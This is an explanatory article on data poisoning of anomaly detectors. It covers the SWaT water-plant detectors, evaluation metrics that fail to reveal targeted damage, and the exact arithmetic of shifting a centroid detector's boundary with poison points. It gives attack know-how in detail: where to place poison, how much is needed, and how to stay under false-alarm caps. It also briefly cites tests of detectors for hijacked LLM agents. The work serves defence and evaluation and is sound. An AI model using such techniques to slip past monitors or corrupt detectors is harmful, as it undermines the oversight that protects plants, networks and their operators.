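# Data poisoning of anomaly detectors that standard evaluation scores fail to reveal

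## How anomaly detectors learn, are scored and can be poisoned

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that depart from an expected pattern, such as a fraudulent payment, a failing bearing or an intruder's traffic on a company network. Engineers usually have many records of normal operation and few of the events they want to detect, so many detectors learn from normal data alone and flag whatever departs far enough from it. These detectors can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but they depend on the training data being normal. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data, and an attacker who inserts or alters the right records can change what the detector treats as normal. This can be hard to discover because the scores engineers use to judge a detector may barely change.

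### The parts of a detector

Much of the research uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down water plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator values recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four more days that include 36 attacks. In some of these attacks, the intruder sends the controller a falsely low water level for a tank, so the controller keeps the inflow open and the tank overflows.

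In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) monitored such a plant with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training adjusts the network until it reconstructs normal data with little error. It then reproduces ordinary combinations of readings well, such as a level that rises while the inflow valve is open, but reproduces unfamiliar ones badly.

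The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score, which measures how much an input differs from normal data. At each time step, the monitor takes the largest absolute gap between any sensor's reading and its reconstruction. It then takes the smallest of these gaps over a short window of time steps and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. For example, if the data is scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, gaps of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.15 in a window of three steps give an anomaly score of 0.15 and no alarm. Gaps of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.24 give a score of 0.24 and an alarm. Taking the minimum prevents a single spike from raising an alarm, but it also makes the monitor miss any attack whose gap drops below the threshold at least once in every window.

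Other detectors compute the score differently. The simplest, the centroid detector, averages all the training points and scores an input by its distance from that average. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed it mathematically in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT, including one that scores an input by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point and one that scores it by how few random splits are needed to isolate it. Each of these detectors has a model fitted to supposedly normal data, an anomaly score and a threshold.

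### Why detectors keep learning

Normal behaviour changes over time. Network traffic varies with the time of day, as Kloft and Laskov note, and a computer's system calls depend on which programs are running. Industrial plants also change. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times from the same testbed, where the drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. Operators deal with this by retraining on recent data, so the detector learns from data produced by the environment it monitors.

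Nobody can check such a stream record by record. One precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, and Kravchik and colleagues assume that the plant does this. This keeps out abrupt changes but lets in anything with an anomaly score just under the threshold, so an attacker can use such data to move the model a little at each retraining.

Detectors trained once, from an archive, have a similar weakness. The archive may combine exports from several databases with operators' notes on when an attack began and ended. Ozbek and colleagues point out that a missing label or a misaligned time window can accidentally leave attack readings among the "normal" ones. The term "contamination" covers both such accidents and deliberate poisoning.

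### How engineers score a detector

Engineers score a detector by running it on an evaluation set, a collection of inputs with known labels, and counting the outcomes in a table called the confusion matrix. The counts below are invented for a water-plant monitor tested on 10,000 readings, 200 of them from attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack readings | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
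| Normal readings | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,800 |

Five common scores follow from these counts.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real attacks | 160 / 258 | 0.62 |
| Recall | Share of attack readings that raise an alarm | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | Share of attack readings that raise no alarm; one minus recall | 40 / 200 | 0.20 |
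| False-alarm rate | Share of normal readings that raise an alarm | 98 / 9,800 | 0.01 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 320 / 458 | 0.70 |

In this example, 38% of the alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because normal readings outnumber attack readings by 49 to 1. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. To balance the two, Ozbek and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate labelled validation set.

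F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, so detectors with similar F1 scores can have different miss rates. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests on uncontaminated data, the local outlier factor (which compares how densely the training data lie around an input and around its neighbours) had an F1 of 0.876 and a miss rate of 14%. A detector based on angles between points had an F1 of 0.874 and a miss rate of 20%. High recall alone can also mislead. A twelfth detector, which the researchers dropped from the comparison, had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of 0.11 and an F1 of 0.20. About 12% of the readings were attack readings, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every reading would have had a higher F1, about 0.22.

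All five scores are calculated at a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from highest to lowest. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. Perfect ordering gives 1 and random ordering gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalies, which is why Ozbek and colleagues excluded their twelfth detector.

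Suppose two attack readings have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three normal readings have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an attack reading with a normal one. The attack reading has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 against 0.4, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Software often estimates it as average precision, which averages the precision at each threshold that flags another anomaly, weighted by the gain in recall. In the small case, precision is 1 when the first attack reading is flagged and 2/3 when the second is, for an average of 0.83. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare anomalies are. If there were ten copies of each normal reading, AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs would not change. But ten false alarms would come before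 the second attack reading, so precision there would drop to 2/12 and the average would fall to 0.58.

These numbers also depend on what counts as one item. Ozbek and colleagues scored single readings for most of their detectors, but for one they scored windows of 30 time steps and labelled a window anomalous if any step in it belonged to an attack. A miss was therefore a whole window for that detector and a single reading for the others. Some time-series benchmarks also apply point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous interval as detected if the detector raises a single alarm within it.

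### What the attacker can touch and know

An attacker needs at least a way to add data. Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker with "append" but not "write" permission. For example, someone who sends traffic to a server cannot edit its stored records, but the traffic ends up in the next training set. In systems that learn from labelled examples, the attacker would often also need to get a false label attached to the data. This isn't necessary when a detector is trained on supposedly normal data, because everything in the training set is treated as normal.

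Kravchik and colleagues consider a plant where an attacker has replaced or reprogrammed a sensor, or sends false values down its cable. The detector and the programmable logic controller (the small computer that runs the pumps and valves) then receive the same false values, so the attacker can use one sensor both to steer the plant and to add false values to the detector's training data. Spare sensors help against faults but offer little protection against this attack, because the attacker can often reach all the sensors in one place.

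An attacker who breaks into the historian, the server that archives a plant's readings, gains access to existing records. Ozbek and colleagues simulated adding attack readings to the training pool and distorting normal readings with random noise. They set the number of affected records at 1% to 10% of the clean pool. Added records equal to 10% of the clean pool make up 9.09% of the enlarged pool, a difference that matters when comparing poisoning rates across papers.

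An attacker has the most freedom when they control the training process itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists control over a model's parameters and over the learning algorithm's source code, including third-party libraries, as capabilities distinct from control over training data. An organisation that outsources its training gives the contractor this kind of access.

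An attacker with access can still fail to poison a detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of autoencoders on SWaT, the poisoning algorithms found usable input for only four of ten attacks, even after the researchers clipped the attacks to smaller magnitudes. To be usable, the poison had to let the attack pass without an alarm and cause no false alarms on valid data.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the training data and model architecture, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. Studies of poisoned detectors tend to assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Kloft and Laskov argue that security should not depend on keeping the algorithm secret, and that an attacker who eavesdrops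 on the same network can collect roughly the same training data and rebuild the model. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learned parameters and the retraining schedule, reasoning that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about a well-informed insider or intelligence service, but weaker evidence about a casual intruder. Ozbek and colleagues assume a gray-box attacker who knows how the pipeline represents its data but does not optimise the poison against the model.

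### Kinds of attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, drew up the classification that much of this literature still uses. They call an attack causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only exploits a finished detector. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the detector as false negatives, whereas an availability attack disrupts normal service, usually through false positives. Their own examples concern spam filters. For the water plant, the combinations look like this:

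| | Missed anomalies (integrity) | False alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| During training (causative) | Feed in readings that drift towards a false low level, so that a later overflow attack passes as normal | Feed in readings that make ordinary operation look abnormal after retraining |
| On a finished detector (exploratory) | Shape the false readings during the attack so that they stay under the threshold | Send junk readings until the operators switch the monitor off |

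Barreno and colleagues add a third distinction, a spectrum from targeted attacks on a particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. The cases most relevant here are in the upper left cell and towards the targeted end of the spectrum. In these cases, the attacker wants the detector to accept one target anomaly, such as a specific false tank level, and has good reason to leave the rest of the detector's behaviour unchanged.

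Vassilev and colleagues use some of the same words differently in the NIST taxonomy, last updated in March 2025. Their "availability poisoning" category covers attacks that typically degrade a model on all inputs, whichever kind of error results. Their integrity category covers targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a trigger, a pattern planted during training. The boundary between the categories is unclear for anomaly detectors. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of centroid detectors and of industrial attack detectors under availability, but Kloft and Laskov classify their own attack on a centroid detector as a causative integrity attack.

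Vassilev and colleagues state that availability poisoning usually shows up in precision, recall, F1 and the area under the curve. That is a fair expectation for indiscriminate damage, but not for every attack that their taxonomy classes as availability poisoning. When Ozbek and colleagues added randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the clean training pool, the F1 of the local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, a drop large enough to show up in any competent evaluation. By contrast, the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues designed counts as successful only if the detector misses the chosen attack and still raises no false alarms on normal data, so the false-alarm rate cannot be relied on to reveal it.

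## What it means for a score to miss the damage

Kravchik and colleagues' criterion covers one chosen attack and one score, the false-alarm rate. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, gives a broader definition. It describes an integrity violation as malicious activity that evades detection "without compromising normal system operation", but this does not specify how an operator would know that operation is normal. In practice the operator looks at a score, so a usable definition has to specify which score and which data it is computed on.

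### A definition

Take two detectors built by the same procedure. One learns from clean data, and the other learns from the same data after an attacker has added or altered some records. Each gets its threshold in whatever way the operator normally sets it. Call the operator's score M, the evaluation set E and the target anomalies T. The damage is hidden from M on E if two conditions hold:

- M on E differs between the two detectors by no more than it ordinarily varies when the operator retrains on clean data.
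- The miss rate on T is much higher for the poisoned detector than for the clean one.

"Much higher" needs a number fixed in advance, such as a rise of 50 percentage points.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 attack readings for the previous section's invented water-plant monitor come from the target anomaly, a false low level in one tank. The clean detector catches all ten, the poisoned one misses all ten, and nothing else changes. F1 then falls from 0.70 to 0.67. That drop reveals the damage if clean retraining moves F1 by only 0.01, but not if it often moves F1 by 0.04. The false-alarm rate is exactly 1% for both detectors.

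Ordinary variation therefore has to be measured by training several clean detectors. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, did something similar for image generators. They altered the training data so that two features, such as high cheekbones and being male, appeared together more often. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds and compared them with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed values in the other. The attack counted as stealthy if the test showed no significant difference in either feature's frequency or in image quality.

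That criterion can miss a sizeable shift when results vary widely between models. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from about 6% to 51% across the twenty models, so such a shift could have passed unnoticed. Unstable training can hide the effects of an attack from an operator in the same way. A non-significant result from ten runs per group also doesn't establish that the groups are the same.

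The image-quality results are less favourable to the attack than the paper's summary suggests. On one of the two generators, the poisoned face models had significantly worse quality scores for both pairs of features tested. Mohus and colleagues still consider the attack stealthy because a real victim would have no clean models for comparison. They are probably right about the victim, but under the definition used here, a score that moves beyond ordinary variation has registered the damage, even if the operator lacks the baseline to recognise it.

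### Why the score, the evaluation set and the target all matter

In the water-plant example, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and F1 falls by 0.03, but the false-alarm rate doesn't change. The same poisoning can therefore show up in one score but not another.

A detector's score can also depend heavily on which harmless cases are in the evaluation set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of detectors meant to catch language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. With attacks at 2% of cases and the threshold unchanged, one detector had a precision of 0.117 when all the harmless cases were benign runs and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives, which are harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks.

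The target also needs careful description, because a detector that is good at catching anomalies in general can still miss the one an attacker would choose. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) describes an unpoisoned detector for a hydraulic system that flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor, with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%. The paper also examines combinations of a monitoring task and up to four sensors under an attacker's control. In 64.7% of these combinations, the attacker could make some small manipulation of the sensors that the detector, to a first approximation, would not register. The detector had reduced its evidence to eight numbers, and an attacker with three or four sensors often had at least eight settings to adjust. When the detector kept all 85 numbers, none of the combinations allowed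 such a manipulation.

Poisoning did not cause these blind spots, so the definition needs a clean detector for comparison. If the clean detector also misses T, the poisoned detector's miss is not evidence of damage.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averaging success rates over random targets is a problem because it mixes easy targets with hard ones. In its experiments, attacks were substantially less effective on examples that models learned reliably during clean training. Cinà and colleagues add that an attack designed for particular test inputs shouldn't be expected to work on others, even of the same class. T should therefore be specific, such as "the false level in tank 1 during filling" rather than "attacks on the plant".

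### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about hidden damage runs as follows:

1. An attacker can influence the training data.
2. The operator judges the detector by M on E.
3. M on E carries little information about how the detector treats T at the threshold in use.
4. The operator therefore sees nothing wrong, although the detector now accepts T.

Whether attackers can influence training depends on the system. Detectors that retrain on live data offer an opening, but an attacker can influence what the model learns only indirectly. *Can't Boil This Frog* describes the attack as a bilevel optimisation, in which the attacker searches for poisoned data and the detector's own training determines the weights that result from each candidate. The data must also stay within limits that the system accepts. Evidence from real incidents is limited. Cinà and colleagues cite manipulated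 chatbots, search suggestions and image-search results as poisoning in practice, but none of these was an anomaly detector.

Researchers have mostly assumed how operators behave. Kloft and Laskov model an operator who watches the false-alarm rate and, if it exceeds a set limit, restores a safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. This routine is plausible because measuring false alarms requires only normal data, while measuring recall requires labelled attacks. It also restricts the attacker somewhat, since moving the boundary of normality towards the target can leave normal inputs outside it and trigger false alarms. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who outsources training and then checks the model's accuracy on separate validation data. Neither is a survey of what operators do, and a careful operator may also inspect training data or investigate incidents that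 raised no alarm.

The evidence is better for a gap between a detector's score and its performance at the working threshold. In the tests on hijacked agents, a recurrent neural network had an AUROC of 0.936. Its threshold was meant to give a recall of 0.80, but recall on the test data was 0.682. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. Not every detector showed this gap. One based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alerts at its threshold on the main test pool. None of these detectors was poisoned, so the results support the premise that a detector can score well and still perform poorly at its threshold, but they don't show that an attacker can exploit the gap.

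The main objection is that a better evaluation would expose the damage. This is correct. If the operator has a clean evaluation set with enough examples of T and reports the miss rate on them separately, the increase will be visible, because damage to T is defined as a rise in that miss rate.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at Melbourne intersections. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy remained at 87.6%. A table of results by vehicle type would have shown the failure, and Dahme lists one among the controls that catch this attack.

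The exact figures deserve caution because they come from three training runs, and the 48 altered labels were about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The paper reports relabelling 192 trucks in the largest attack, but gives the number available for training as about 182. It is also unclear why accuracy stayed the same. If the clean network recognised most trucks, missing nearly all of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points unless results for other vehicles improved. The demonstration is a useful illustration of separate reporting, but a weak measurement of how little poison an attacker needs.

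Separate reporting also requires the operator to know what T is. That is easier for trucks than for anomaly detection, where part of the purpose is to catch attacks nobody has seen. The operator also needs enough independent examples of T. If a detector catches ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches thirty out of thirty, the limit is about 10%. Hundreds of consecutive readings from one attack don't solve this, because they are closer to one example than to hundreds.

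### Four routes to hidden damage

When the premises hold, the damage can escape the score in four ways:

- The target is absent from E. No score calculated on E can then include its loss, which is also why a detector that accepts anomalies carrying a trigger can pass a test in which the trigger never appears.
- The target is present, but other anomalies outweigh it. A complete failure on a few examples then changes the average very little.
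- The score's formula leaves out the change. The false-alarm rate uses no anomalies at all, and AUROC depends on the order of anomaly scores without regard to where the threshold lies.
- The attacker has poisoned the evaluation data or the threshold as well. Attack readings labelled normal in the validation data, for example, may lead the operator to set a threshold high enough to let the target through.

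These routes can combine. An operator might have only two examples of the target in E and rely on AUROC. Even a visible change in the anomaly scores of those two examples would then reveal little about whether they raise alarms.

### Inconspicuous data and hidden damage

Papers on poisoning often call an attack "stealthy", but the word can refer to either the poisoned records or their effect on the model. Poisoned records can look ordinary and still do damage that every standard test reveals.

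Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this case in models that predict a number, such as a house price or a loan's interest rate. Their attacker chooses poison to maximise

α × (prediction error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

The researchers measured the model's error on clean validation data after training it on the poison, and they rescaled the two quantities so that neither would dominate. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on keeping the poison inconspicuous. For a single poison point, the formula for risk is lowest about one standard deviation above or below the clean model's prediction, where the point can shift the model's predictions while looking like ordinary noise.

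This worked against several defences that discard or down-weight points with unusual errors. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly selects the training points that the model fits best. At α = 0.1, most of the defences produced a higher test error than using no defence. In an illustrative example, TRIM discarded genuine points and kept all the poisoned ones.

The attack, however, raised the average error on test data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed it to affect predictions indiscriminately and measured its success with the same kind of score an operator would use. Test error fell as the poison became less conspicuous. The poison was hard to find in the training set, but anyone with clean test data and a reliable baseline could see the damage. The study is therefore strong evidence about the limits of data filters, but it shows no damage that standard scores miss.

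Mohus and colleagues rank the poison itself by what a simple checker would need to know about the clean data:

| Level | What the attack changes | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | The original number |
| 1 | How often one feature takes each value | The distribution of each feature |
| 2 | How often two features occur together, with each feature's own frequency unchanged | The joint distribution of each pair |

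Suppose a dataset records two features as present (1) or absent (0). Replacing one 0–1 record and one 1–0 record with one 1–1 record and one 0–0 record leaves both features as common as before but makes them occur together more often. Higher-level changes involve three or more features, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. A dataset with 51 variables, like the one from the SWaT water plant, has 1,275 pairs and 20,825 groups of three.

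A high level doesn't mean the damage is hidden. The attack by Mohus and colleagues is at level 2, and image quality still worsened on one generator. The attack could also be large, replacing up to 58% of the training images for one pair of features while leaving both features' frequencies unchanged.

The reverse combination is possible too. In a second experiment, Dahme put a bright white square in the corner of each poisoned spectrogram, the image of a sound that the network uses as input. Someone looking through the images could spot the squares, but overall accuracy was 87.44%, almost the same as before. (The square itself turned out to be unnecessary, as the network misclassified trucks equally often without it.)

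*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) measures how often its attack succeeds. A separate experiment trains an isolation forest, a detector based on random splits, on clean data and tests whether it flags the poisoned records. The F1 and area under the precision–recall curve reported for this second experiment measure how well the isolation forest detects the poison. A low F1 there means that the poison is hard to find, but it doesn't show whether the attacked classifier's own F1 changed.

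### Hard cases

Natural drift can have the same effect as poisoning. Suppose a plant replaces a pump, and tank levels that were once unusually low become normal during filling. After retraining, the detector may accept an attacker's false low reading, with no change in F1. The plant is as exposed as if someone had poisoned the data, but there is no poison to remove, so this isn't hidden damage from poisoning.

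A detector that keeps retraining should be compared with one trained on the same period's data without the poison. Last month's detector is a poor baseline because the plant may have changed since then. Researchers can make the right comparison because they know which records they altered, but an operator usually can't. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random because, they note, a split by date would have made it hard to separate the effect of poisoning from natural changes in the data.

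Poisoning that lowers every score is a simpler case. When Ozbek and colleagues' contamination more than halved the F1 of the local outlier factor, the damage was visible in the score. An operator could still blame drift or forget to run the evaluation, but that would be a failure to act on the score. The warning may also come late. Vassilev and colleagues note in their taxonomy for NIST that catching poisoning during testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it during training.

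Poisoning can also improve a score. A detector trained to accept a wider range of inputs may miss the target but also raise fewer false alarms on normal data. In the water-plant example, missing the ten target readings lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.67 while false alarms stayed at 98. If false alarms fell to 79, F1 would return to 0.70 and would not reveal the damage. If they fell to 40, F1 would rise to 0.77.

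If that rise in F1 exceeds ordinary variation, the damage no longer meets the definition, because the score has changed. But the change looks like an improvement, so an operator who investigates only falls in F1 would still put this detector into service. Mohus and colleagues similarly note that a change in image quality is detectable in either direction, but that a worse result would probably arouse more suspicion.

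## Moving the centre of the normal data

Researchers usually have to measure the effects of poisoning by experiment, but the centroid detector is simple enough for them to calculate exactly how much poison an attacker needs and when the false-alarm rate would reveal the attack. The detector raises an alarm at any input outside a sphere of radius r whose centre is the mean of its training data.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this attack in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov extended their work to more realistic conditions, most fully in the 2012 journal version of their study. Several intrusion detection systems have used centroid detectors, partly because they are fast. The textbook by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) begins its account of training-time attacks with a simple case of this kind, in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*.

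### How a poison point moves the centre

The detector starts with n clean training points. It updates after each new point only if that point falls inside its sphere, which has a fixed radius. How far the centre moves depends on how the detector handles old data.

With a growing memory, the detector keeps every point it has accepted. If it holds m points, a new point x moves the centre from c to

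c + (x − c) / (m + 1).

With a fixed window, the detector holds n points and discards one, y, whenever it accepts a new one. The centre then moves to

c + (x − y) / n.

The "average-out" discard rule is the easiest to analyse. It subtracts the current centre instead of a real data point, so y = c. The detector needs to store only the centre, and each old point's influence fades gradually.

The attacker knows where the centre c is, can only add points, and has a target anomaly outside the sphere. A useful poison point has to lie inside the sphere, so it can be written as x = c + b, where b is a vector no longer than the radius r. With a growing memory or average-out, each poison point moves the centre by b divided by the number of points.

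Only movement towards the target helps the attacker. The component of b in that direction equals the length of b multiplied by the cosine of the angle between b and the direction of the target. It is largest when b has length r and points straight at the target, so the most effective poison point is where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary of the sphere. After each update the attacker places the next point on the new boundary, further along the same line.

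Relative displacement, D, is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, divided by r, the radius of the boundary. A target that starts 3r from the centre is 2r outside the boundary, so the detector accepts it once D reaches 2.

### Growing memory against a fixed window

With a growing memory, the first poison point adds 1/(n + 1) to D, the second adds 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i poison points,

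D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The two sides are almost equal when n is large, so the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points. For n = 1,000 and D = 2, this gives 6,389, while summing the series term by term gives 6,393. As Nelson and Joseph found, the number of points needed grows exponentially with displacement, because each poison point moves the centre less than the one before.

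With average-out, each poison point adds exactly 1/n to D. After i poison points, D = i/n, so reaching the same target takes only 2,000 points. Both results agree with Kloft and Laskov's theorems.

| Target's distance from the original centre | D needed | Points needed, growing memory | Points needed, average-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2r | 0.2 | 221 | 200 |
| 2r | 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
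| 5r | 4 | 53,598 | 4,000 |

The growing memory gives strong protection only against distant targets. For a target just outside the boundary, an attacker needs almost the same amount of poison against either detector. Legitimate data also loses influence at the same rate as poison, so the detector adapts more and more slowly to real changes. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of poison points needed.

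These counts assume an update after every point. If the detector retrains in batches, all the poison in one batch has to fit inside the same sphere, so a single retraining can never move the centre by a full radius. The attacker can still succeed by spreading the poison over several rounds. With a growing memory and T rounds, the best schedule increases the total number of stored points by the same factor each time, and the number of poison points needed is

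n × [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1].

For the target at 3r and n = 1,000, this means the attacker needs 26,000 points over three rounds, about 8,300 over ten, or about 6,500 over a hundred.

### Other ways to discard old data

Kloft and Laskov prove that D is still i/n on average if the detector discards a random point. The average position of a randomly chosen point is the current centre, so the expected update is the same as with average-out.

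Discarding the oldest point makes the attack faster. During the first n updates, the detector discards honest points from around the original centre while the current centre moves towards the target. Each update therefore adds about (1 + D)/n to D, so D is roughly e^(i/n) − 1 after i updates. After that, the detector discards early poison, and progress settles at about two radii for every n points. Reaching the target at 3r takes about 1,160 points instead of 2,000. These figures follow from the update formula of Kloft and Laskov, who treat the oldest-out rule as similar to average-out and don't work out the difference.

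Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one is more promising, because it should keep the training data varied. A new poison point would then tend to replace earlier poison nearby, leaving the honest points in place. The attacker's best move is also harder to find, because they have to work out, for each stored point, which location would replace it and move the centre furthest towards the target, and then choose the best of these locations.

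Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the radius for an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1%, added 500 poison points and averaged the results over ten runs. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points. In low-dimensional spaces the detector resisted the attack about as well as one with a growing memory, but in 100 dimensions its centre was easier to move than the average-out detector's.

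This happens because, in many dimensions, even the nearest stored point is usually far away, so replacing it moves the centre a long way. For n stored points in d dimensions, Kloft and Laskov estimate the gain from each replacement at roughly (1/n)^(1/d) radii, before dividing by n. With 100 points, that is 0.1 radii in two dimensions and about 0.95 in a hundred. The estimate assumes that the points divide the sphere into equal, tightly packed cells, so it explains the trend better than the exact speeds.

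### When honest data pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. A real server or plant also produces honest data, which pulls the centre back. Suppose a fraction v of new points are poison, the honest points average to the original centre, and the detector accepts all of them. With average-out, a poison point adds 1/n to D and an honest point subtracts D/n on average. The expected change from one new point is

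[v − (1 − v)D] / n.

This is positive while D is small and reaches zero at D = v/(1 − v), where the poison and the honest data balance. Starting from D = 0, the expected displacement after i new points of either kind is

v/(1 − v) × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i],

which is Kloft and Laskov's result. It approaches the limit but never passes it.

| Attacker's share of new data | Limit on D | Farthest target accepted, measured from the original centre |
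|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.053r |
| 10% | 0.111 | 1.111r |
| 50% | 1 | 2r |

To bring a target within reach, the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), which is two-thirds for the target at 3r. (Kloft and Laskov's 2012 text reverses the inequality in its condition for a failed attack, but their formulas and experiments agree with the version here.) With n = 1,000 and a 10% share, the centre moves 90% of the way to its limit after about 2,560 new points, about 256 of them poison. Further poison mostly keeps the centre where it is.

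The limit applies to the average, and the actual centre fluctuates around it. For the same window and share, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii once the centre has settled. A patient attacker might therefore occasionally get the detector to accept a target slightly beyond the limit. The fluctuations shrink as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and a 5% share, displacement closely followed the formula over 500,000 updates.

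*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) restricted this part of its analysis to average-out because it was the easiest rule to analyse, but the limit also holds for some other rules. If the centre settles at D, the attacker's points lie at D + 1 along the line to the target and the honest ones average to zero, so D = v(D + 1), which has the same solution. This applies when the detector discards the oldest point or a random one, and also to a growing memory, which approaches the limit more slowly. It doesn't cover nearest-out, where the attacker's choice of points affects which ones are discarded, so the share of poison in the window may differ from its share of new data.

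### Why a cap on false alarms helps

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point is unrealistic. As the sphere moves towards the target, honest points on the opposite side can fall outside it, and the detector rejects them. Fewer honest points then pull the centre back, and those still accepted lie closer to the target on average. Both effects let the attacker move the centre faster, which leaves more honest points outside the sphere.

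But every normal point outside the sphere is also a false alarm, and in Kloft and Laskov's model, the operator restores a safe version of the detector once the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap, α.

While the rate stays under the cap, the loss of honest points can weaken the pull back by at most αD. The remaining honest points can lean towards the target by at most α radii on average, because all of them lie within one radius of the original centre. Adding these two amounts to the earlier balance gives

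D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With a cap of 0.5%, the limits for shares of 5%, 10% and 50% rise only slightly, to 0.058, 0.117 and 1.01. With a cap of 5%, they rise to 0.108, 0.170 and 1.105. The proof also assumes that honest data is symmetric about the original centre along the line of attack, so that restoring the safe version gives the attacker no advantage.

In this case, operators can limit the damage by routinely monitoring a score. This works because the radius is fixed, so the detector can't accept more on one side without accepting less on the other.

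However, the cap does not replace the limit on the attacker's share, because the bound on D goes to infinity as v approaches 1. The false-alarm rate also stays unchanged while the sphere moves through empty space. Suppose all the honest data lies within 0.5r of the original centre because the operator chose a generous radius. The centre can then move by 0.5r before any honest point falls outside the sphere. An attacker who supplies 30% of the new data can move it by about 0.43r on average, enough to make the detector accept a target at 1.4r. The false-alarm rate is zero before and after the attack, so it gives no sign of the damage. A tighter radius would make the cap more useful but would cause more false alarms in ordinary operation.

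The operator also has to measure the false-alarm rate on legitimate traffic alone. Well-placed poison never raises an alarm, so if half the traffic is poison, the alarm rate over all traffic is half the true false-alarm rate.

### The experiments on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and randomly selected 2,950 as normal data. They generated 69 attack requests by running 20 exploits from the Metasploit penetration-testing framework. They adjusted details such as web addresses so that the attacks wouldn't stand out for irrelevant reasons.

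The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled to remove the effect of length. Before poisoning, its normalised area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates below 1% averaged 0.987, where 1 is perfect.

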